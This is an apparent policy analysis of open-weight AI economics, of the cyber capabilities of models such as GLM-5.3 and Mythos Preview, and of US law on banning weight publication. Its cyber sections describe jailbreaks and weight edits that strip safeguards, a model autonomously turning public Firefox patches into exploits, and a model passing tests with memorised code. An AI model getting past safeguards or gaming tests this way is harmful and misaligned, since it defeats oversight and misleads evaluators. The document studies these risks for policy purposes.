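Commoditization happens when competing products become interchangeable, so buyers choose on price. Suppose a task is worth $6 to a customer and costs $1 in computing. If only one closed model can do it, that model's developer can charge up to $6. Once an open-weight model can do it too, any company with suitable hardware can sell the same service without having paid for training, and competition pulls the price towards $1. The closed model's developer loses the $5 margin that could have paid for its next model, and can earn a margin only on work that still needs a frontier model.

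*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes this competition on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

The price of a given capability usually falls because a cheaper model reaches it, and less often because a seller cuts an existing model's price. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) found that changes in models' own prices made up only 0.02 per cent of the price variation on OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. The drop in cost from Claude Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the British cyber tests is an extreme example of a cheaper model reaching the same capability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*,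 an economics working paper, found that open models were priced 90 per cent below closed ones of the same intelligence.

The discount is often smaller for the strongest open models, which need a lot of hardware. In July 2026 the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper.

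### What OpenRouter covers

The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in OpenRouter's usage fell from 55 per cent in January 2026 to 33 per cent in June, according to Dawn. Tunguz published a snapshot from early June that put the share of all open-weight models at 69 per cent. By late September it was about 60 per cent, OpenRouter's head of insights wrote in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. The two counts may use different methods, but they don't show the open share continuing to rise over the summer.

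OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled just under 1 per cent of all language-model use in 2025. By late September 2026 it had grown to 164 trillion tokens a week, or about 23 trillion a day. But Fireworks, a single model-hosting company, was already processing more than 40 trillion a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

OpenRouter's users have chosen a service built for switching between models, and Kedrosky (2026) notes in *Chart of the Day* that developers keen to stay at the frontier dominate its user base. The data excludes people who pay for a chatbot subscription, large firms that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Nagle and Yue think that on balance it overstates the use of open models. The fall from 55 to 33 per cent is therefore good evidence about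 developers who can switch easily, but weak evidence about the companies and consumers who provide most of the revenue.

Closed developers' weekly income from OpenRouter roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and late September 2026, even though their share of spending fell from 97 to 74 per cent. Nagle and Yue estimated revenue in one week of September 2025 at $4.2 million for closed models and $142,000 for open ones. In late September 2026, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens, down from $0.77 in January 2025. At that price, 164 trillion tokens a week cost about $23 million. Open-weight models took 26 per cent of spending, which leaves about $17 million for closed ones. The two revenue estimates use different methods, so the growth figure is approximate.

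### Where the money went in 2026

The software company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, and publishes monthly figures on it. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with later Vercel figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

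| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average open-weight price as a share of the closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | Under 34% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 10% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | 12% |

Cheap models gained usage in the spring but little revenue. DeepSeek went from less than 1 per cent of tokens in April to a quarter in July, mostly by taking consumer-facing work from Google. The open-weight share of spending began to rise only when open models came close enough to the frontier to handle long agent tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which sold at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, account for the whole rise in that share in July. Models like these would be the biggest threat to a project funded by sales.

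Total spending on the gateway rose by 37 per cent that month, so spending on closed models still rose by about 30 per cent. Anthropic's models accounted for 65 per cent of spending but only 30 per cent of tokens. In coding, DeepSeek's models accounted for nearly a third of the volume, but Anthropic's for more than four fifths of the spending. Vercel values all traffic at list prices, so these figures leave out private discounts.

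Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites the company's stock-market filing, which reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of almost $33 billion. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that by August Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since releasing its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Its sales therefore rose several-fold while open models were taking over OpenRouter.

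### Why customers kept paying

Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost about six times as much as open ones, handled 80 per cent of the tokens and took over 95 per cent of the revenue. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers between 57 and 80 per cent of their total spending on the platform, which implies that most of the money was spent in such cases.

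Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but cannot tell how much each one matters. Some customers may also have been right about quality, since the comparison relies partly on public benchmarks, on which open models do better than on private tests.

Lisk's results also suggest that open models put little direct competitive pressure on closed ones at the time. He estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the price of one closed product increased demand for another closed product by about 1.3 per cent, but demand for an open one by less than 0.1 per cent. His data ends in February 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released. His estimates also depend on an assumed size for the total market, though the difference between closed and open products remained when he varied that assumption.

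Interconnects expects the premium to last because people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one. It expects open models to become a commodity that businesses adopt for narrower jobs, while closed developers form an oligopoly at the top of the market. Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, is less sure that the top will keep growing. He argues in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) that much business work, perhaps including accounting, needs only a certain level of ability, so a firm gains little by buying a more capable model for it. If Glyman is right, the share of work that earns a frontier margin will shrink as open models improve, even if frontier models improve equally fast.

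Autumn data gives his view some support. Spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent across August and September, although usage kept rising. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that Ramp's chief economist partly blamed price competition for the slowdown. OpenAI had halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, and Anthropic had sharply cut the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Ramp's October figure was a new peak, but only 1.65 per cent above September's.

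Whether lower prices reduce revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. OpenRouter's estimate fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and to 1.2 early in the fourth, according to UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026). At an elasticity of 5.5, a 10 per cent price cut increases revenue by about 40 per cent. At 1.2, it increases revenue by less than 1 per cent, and the seller also needs more computing power to serve the extra usage.

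Open models only partly explain the price cuts, because closed developers also compete with one another. OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, for less than three weeks in July and August. Their daily usage on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, respectively, and most of the gain came from other developers' customers, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. A joint project of the leading closed developers would end this competition among them and could charge more for work that only it could do.

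### What customers did in June 2026

In June 2026, American export-control restrictions suddenly cut customers off from a frontier model, Claude Fable 5. Within four days of its release on 9 June, customers of Vercel's gateway were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI meanwhile let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

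Some customers looked for alternatives after losing Fable. Z.ai began selling access to GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the model's daily traffic on the gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable had made him realise the model was almost like a drug, and that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative.

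Fable 5's daily volume quickly returned almost exactly to its earlier level, and in July the model accounted for 13.2 per cent of spending on the gateway, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, then returned to 65 per cent in July. Nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July had not used it before. However, the model had previously been on sale for only four days, so most of July's customers could have been new even if every early user had come back. Vercel's conclusion that the work returned but the customers were different is therefore too strong.

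There is less evidence on GPT-5.6, but the response to the discounts suggests that OpenAI's customers also soon came back. Nearly a third of those who tried a discounted model kept using it afterwards.

The restrictions also do not explain the rise of open models very well. Open models' share of Vercel's tokens had almost tripled between April and June, and it kept rising after Fable 5 came back. GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's customers could also use Opus 4.8 during the three weeks Fable 5 was unavailable, which made it easier to wait.

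A paused project would be in a different position, because it would keep selling its existing model while competitors released newer ones. Customers switch much sooner in that situation. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Many customers move to the same developer's next model. Kimi K3, for example, accounted for 82 per cent of Moonshot's traffic by the final week of July. A project with no next model would lose some of those customers to outsiders, though probably more slowly than a six-week half-life implies, because its older model wouldn't be competing with a successor from the same project.

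### How funding turns a floor into pressure

A joint project could be funded by contributions from its member states, by sales, or by both. Contributions would protect it from market pressure but may not be enough to fund frontier development. The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would spend roughly 10 to 12 billion euros a year. OpenAI's operating loss in a single recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, according to *Financial Times* figures that Freedom Bunker repeats. Anthropic lost only $567 million, so sales can nearly cover a frontier developer's costs, at least while its models are among the best.

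A budget with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose a project costs $20 billion a year and its income exactly covers that. If it stops developing new models, its costs fall by 40 per cent, to $12 billion a year. Outside developers then catch up, and the project loses part of its sales income, meaning what is left from sales after paying for the computers that serve customers. The loss might be 40 per cent if many customers stay out of trust or habit, as they did in 2025, or 80 per cent if most of them leave or demand the open-model price.

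| Source of income before the halt | Yearly balance if 40% of sales income is lost | Yearly balance if 80% of sales income is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | +$8 billion | +$8 billion |
| Half contributions, half sales | +$4 billion | $0 |
| Sales only | $0 | −$8 billion |

The project can afford an indefinite halt if

s × l ≤ c

where s is the share of its income that comes from sales, l is the share of sales income that it loses, and c is the share of its costs that it saves. With l = 0.8 and c = 0.4, sales can make up at most half of its income. Data centres and loans still cost money during a pause, however. If the project saves only 20 per cent of its costs, sales can make up no more than a quarter.

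A shorter halt is easier to finance because income falls gradually. Suppose the project lives on sales alone and its sales income falls evenly by 80 per cent over 10.5 months, the time outsiders needed to catch up in the mixed case of the earlier illustration. If it cuts its costs by 40 per cent, it runs a surplus for a little over five months, which covers the deficits of the next five. It can therefore stop for 10.5 months without borrowing, after which it loses $8 billion a year. If it cuts its costs by only 20 per cent, its money runs out after about five months. Even a project that depends entirely on sales could afford the pauses of a few weeks that companies took in 2026, but not one of several years.

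The budget assumes that contributions will not fall, but members might cut them if they could download a comparable model for free. A contribution-funded project that lost 40 per cent of its income this way would have $12 billion left, just enough to cover its costs during a halt. Multi-year commitments would make such cuts harder.

Dependence on sales can also grow over time. The institution that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would rely on customers only in its later stages, when its models were most dangerous and it might most need to stop. Forethought's project would have equity investors, so it would be closer to the bottom row of the table from the start. Its governments could reduce the pressure by agreeing in advance to cover losses during a pause.

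Staying ahead might not secure the project's income either. In Ramp's data, the top 1 per cent of spenders account for 80 per cent of spending on tokens. A project that sold to the same market would depend on a few firms with good reason to look for savings. Customers on Vercel's gateway can switch models by changing one line of code.

### Galileo and free GPS

The European Union has already tried to build a paid service alongside a free one. It planned its Galileo satellite navigation system as a partnership in which private companies would pay about two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites and recover the money by charging for services. The American GPS signal was free to everyone, and in 2000 the United States had stopped deliberately reducing its accuracy for civilians. The companies doubted that they could earn enough, did not want to bear the risk, and quarrelled over how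 to divide the work. Negotiations with them collapsed in 2007, and the Union took over the project, setting aside 3.4 billion euros of public money through 2013.

Competition from GPS, which is free to use, helped end private funding for Galileo, but the project survived because governments wanted a navigation system that the United States did not control. Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016, years late, and its basic signal is free. A joint AI project could also lose its market to a free competitor and still continue if its members had their own reasons to fund it.

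An AI project is in an easier position than Galileo was in some ways. An extra GPS user costs the operator nothing, but somebody has to pay for the computing power behind every answer from an AI model, so open weights do not make the service free. Closed AI developers also have billions of dollars in sales, whereas Galileo's investors had only forecasts.

Other differences make it harder. Galileo could arrive years late and still be useful, because receivers are more accurate when they combine its signals with those of GPS. A language model that arrived years late would have few users, and its developer would have to keep spending to replace it. The political case for paying would also be weaker. The United States could have switched off or degraded GPS in a crisis, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded. Governments would be paying mainly for influence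 over later models, which outside developers might decide not to publish.

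## Capability tests: what open models make available to anyone

A joint project that had lost its market could still give early warning of dangerous abilities. These abilities appear first in frontier models and become public after a lag, when somebody publishes the weights of a model that has them. During that lag, whoever has the frontier model can find out what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. A project that stopped training would lose this advantage once outsiders caught up, so its members might conclude that they had to keep training more capable models to protect themselves.

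The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can put defences in place. She distinguishes frontier targets, such as AGI, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can track how close anyone is to AGI by watching the largest training runs, but the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls quickly after the first model acquires it. Toner concludes that stopping the spread for good would require ever more intrusive controls, and that it is better to use the delay to build defences.

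Her argument covers only misuse. She doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

### Claude Mythos Preview's head start

Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It described the model as the first that could build sophisticated exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability eventually. The company therefore gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing.

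Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, which Anthropic says is more than all sources reported in any single month of 2025.

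Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that has come closest to Mythos Preview in published tests. Z.ai announced it in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared the two models on ExploitBench, a set of vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. In July the best open model was Kimi K3. NIST found that it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but it never gained full control of the target in the joint British and American test.

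On this measure, the head start lasted four to five months. Broader measures put Mythos Preview further ahead. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks put it about seven months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.3's score on that index is level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 has probably matched Mythos Preview at one kind of browser attack but not at hacking in general.

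Japan's AI Safety Institute, which unlike Anthropic does not compete with Z.ai, also found a large improvement. It concluded in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made its gains in coding and agent work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. An adaptation buffer can therefore end without anyone training a new model from scratch. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make published models much better at hacking. But Z.ai has far more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its success does not mean that a criminal group could have done the same.

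### The Firefox study

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. Attackers who recognise such a fix can work out which flaw it repairs and attack people still running the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers gave the model the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help.

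GLM-5.3 had to produce a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to do some of this preparation, but only once.

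Mythos Preview had done similar work earlier in the year. Anthropic reported that the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3's six out of six does not show that it is the better model, because it could choose among all the fixes waiting for each release, while Anthropic counted success for each patch separately.

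The study also shows that the head start did not remove every flaw from Firefox, one of the most closely examined programs in the world. Half a year after Mozilla began using Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could still find a second flaw, which nobody had published, and use it to attack the most recent versions. Mozilla repaired the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Published fixes can also help attackers for a while, since each one points to a weakness in the version that people are still using.

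Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which may still be too slow. None of these measures requires a frontier model.

### From tests to real attacks

Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early benchmark results suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this work. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did get a Chrome exploit from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. But they gave the model flaws that were already public, which made the task easier.

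A successful test can also overstate a model's skill. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular. About 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined contained memorised code, which may work against a known flaw but is of little use against a new one. This is less of a concern for the Firefox study, in which the model had to attack current versions and use a flaw that was not public.

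The British comparison of open and closed models has a different weakness. One of its simulated networks has about 20 machines, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, and UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, a person who took over at that point might get much further. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could afford many attempts with either.

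There is little evidence from actual attackers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack does not by itself show what open weights contributed. Defenders use the same models, and Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

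### Safeguards that survive modification

An adaptation buffer would last longer if developers could publish a model without its dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove those abilities. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also altered the published weights so that the model refused less and still did most of its normal work. In the Firefox study, no provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise.

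OpenAI used a stricter test before it published gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They show what one well-equipped team could get out of the model in 2025, and are not evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026. The method would still suit a government judging a model before release, because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

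Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material, and the models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A well-funded group could also train for longer. The distillation of DeepSeek's R1 used more than ten times as many tokens as these tests.

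Moonshot tried a similar approach on a leading commercial model, K3.1 Pro, by removing cybersecurity data from its training. By the company's own figures, the model lost little of its hacking ability. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it relies on general programming skill, which buyers want. Fine-tuning might also restore what Moonshot removed, given how much Z.ai added to GLM-5.2 that way. UK AISI thinks no current safeguard guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. A joint project could develop and share better safeguards, but outside developers would have to choose to use them.

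### Whether defence needs a faster frontier

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide access to a new capability or by forecasting it earlier, since preparation can begin once people can clearly see it coming. In 2025 she thought this was already true of models that could help novices make known pathogens. Many of the defences she lists do not need AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and training the operators of critical infrastructure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, because controlling who develops it becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

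Forecasts can be wrong, however. Mythos Preview's abilities arrived about seven months earlier than the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index would have predicted. A project that had stopped could test outsiders' models when they came out, but it would get little warning. Z.ai and Moonshot published the weights of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro within about two weeks of launching the models, which is enough time to run tests but not to fix many of the problems they reveal.

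Advancing faster may also make the danger arrive sooner. Suppose an ability lies 15 ECI points above the project's current model and 23 points above the best open one. The table applies the earlier illustration of a project and its followers to this case, assuming the project keeps advancing after it reaches the ability.

| Project's pace | Outsiders | Project has the ability after | Public has it after | Buffer |
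|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | Any of the three cases | 12.0 months | 18.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 7.5 points a year | Only imitate | 24.0 months | 30.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 7.5 points a year | Mixed | 24.0 months | 27.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 7.5 points a year | Independent | 24.0 months | 18.4 months | None |

If outsiders only imitate, defenders lose nothing by slowing down, because they get the same warning and the ability becomes public a year later. In the mixed case, they lose 2.7 months of warning but gain more than nine months before the public has the ability, which they can use for every defence that does not depend on a frontier model. The defensive argument clearly favours speed only if outsiders are independent. Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on one test although Anthropic had never offered that model for general use, which is some evidence for independence.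 But Z.ai knew that such a model was possible, and Anthropic accuses it of copying the cyber skills of other Claude models.

How much lead defenders need depends on what they protect. Browser makers can ship a repair within days, and Opus 4.6's results in February show that they can use a model well behind the best to find serious flaws. Power companies and hospitals may need years to change their systems, and governments may need years to get new vaccines. A lead of a few months is too short for those preparations, so they have to start from forecasts.

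For software, a smaller lead than today's might be enough. In the mixed case, a project that accepted half of today's lead could slow down by a third. Outsiders would slow down too, so defenders would still get 4.8 months' warning, compared with 6.4 months now. Project Glasswing's defenders had about that long before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

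## United States law on forbidding the publication of weights

Members of a joint project could give defenders more time by limiting how many developers publish strong models, starting with companies under their own jurisdiction. In the United States, Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon have published open-weight models. To stop them, the government would need a legal power over publication and would have to respect the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Most legal scholarship suggests that Congress could require a licence for publishing dangerous models if it drafted the law carefully. In autumn 2026 such a law was still a proposal, and no existing power clearly covered a release by an American company.

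### Whether weights are speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts considered the question in the 1990s, after Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, tried to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him a licence for both the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech. It said the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

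The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* instead reports that the government loosened its rules and the case ended a few years later on a technicality. Either way, no appeals ruling survives, although other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion's reasoning.

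| Case | Court | Holding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Requiring a licence to publish source code violates the First Amendment | Opinion withdrawn; no legal force |
| *Junger* | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Source code is protected, but its function counts when a court weighs the government's interest | Precedent in that circuit |
| *Corley* | Second Circuit, 2001 | The First Amendment covers a program that unlocks DVDs, but a ban on distributing it is lawful | Precedent in that circuit |
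| *The Progressive* | Wisconsin district court, 1979 | A magazine may not print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works | Government dropped the case; no appeals ruling |
| *Defense Distributed* | Fifth Circuit, 2016 | No early order against federal limits on files for 3D-printed guns; the court did not decide whether the files are speech | Settled in 2018; later suits concerned state laws |

None of these courts had to rule on a file that nobody can read. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights fall outside the First Amendment because they are unreadable. He argues that engineers use the billions of numbers to instruct a machine, not to communicate with each other. Even an expert has to run the model or analyse it by computer to learn what it does. He also argues that a thing is not speech just because people can learn from it. He cites the legal scholar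 Orin Kerr's point that padlocks are not speech, even though the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone one.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the litigation risks of American AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) agree that weights are probably unprotected. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because people write, read and discuss those. A ban on publishing weights would therefore be easier to defend than the limits on research in the draft agreement by Scher and his other co-authors. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code. Rozenshtein reads the panel as having expressly left object code undecided, so the opinion supports them less than they suggest. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point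 because the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues the opposite, treating weights as data that represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that curating other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do it. Paradis argues that weights can be speech even though people can't read them, since a photograph stored on a disk is also unreadable until a program decodes it.

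He is right that encoding alone cannot remove protection. But a language model, unlike an encoded photograph, can produce countless statements that nobody chose. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues from this difference that a model's answer is no more its maker's speech than a child's remarks are its parents'. Salib still thinks the First Amendment limits what the government can do, because it also gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that people use to speak.

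Rozenshtein also concedes that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game only because the game's object code is unprotected. In 2024 he thought this mattered little for weights, because most people used closed models or reached a model through the cloud. This reasoning is weaker now that open-weight models handle most of the traffic on some developer services. The companies that host those models need the weights, so a ban on publication would affect their customers too.

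### Licences and prior restraints

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Publishing weights is irreversible, so an effective rule has to apply before release. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules when they restrict speech.

American courts are most suspicious of direct orders not to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test associated with that case, a court may forbid publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In the rare case of *The Progressive*, the government persuaded a judge to forbid publication. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. About six months later, a newspaper printed much of the same information.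 This made an order against one publisher useless, whatever the merits of the government's legal argument, and the government dropped the case.

A licensing system is a milder kind of restraint. As Mark and Scher explain, courts accept one that covers speech if it has clear standards, leads to prompt decisions, allows appeals to a court and makes the government justify each refusal. A licence that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content, needs fewer of these safeguards. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, but they classify limits on open release as a restraint of this kind because they want lawmakers to be prepared if a court disagrees. An outright moratorium would be much closer to the kind of order that the newspapers defeated.

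In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in late October, Vagle (2026) also wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections, though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

It would be hard to test models thoroughly and still decide promptly. Customers move to newer models so quickly that a six-month review could destroy most of a release's commercial value, even without a formal refusal. For the system to work, the government would probably have to publish the tests and pass marks before a developer finished training, and decide within a fixed deadline of a few weeks. It would need enough staff to meet that deadline even when several companies applied at once.

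### How closely a court would examine the law

If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends heavily on the level of scrutiny. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out particular subjects or opinions, and intermediate scrutiny to one that applies regardless of content. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show only that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

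Paradis expects strict scrutiny for laws about the size, development or distribution of language models. Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield expect intermediate scrutiny at most. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defended Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California proposal that would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make mass-casualty weapons, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer can hardly take such precautions with weights that anyone can modify, so the bill would have stopped some open releases. They argued that the bill restricted weights because of what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws, even for source code. California's governor vetoed the bill, so no court tested the argument.

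The way a law identifies dangerous models affects which kind of scrutiny it gets. A limit on training computation, like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose, looks neutral about content because it does not depend on what a model writes, but it is poorly tailored because it also catches harmless models. A test of dangerous capabilities fits the danger much better. However, Mark and Scher point out that examiners have to read a model's text to see whether it explains how to make a biological weapon, and a judge may call that a restriction on content. They also concede that training a model to pass such tests can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, which gives critics an argument that the tests amount to censorship.

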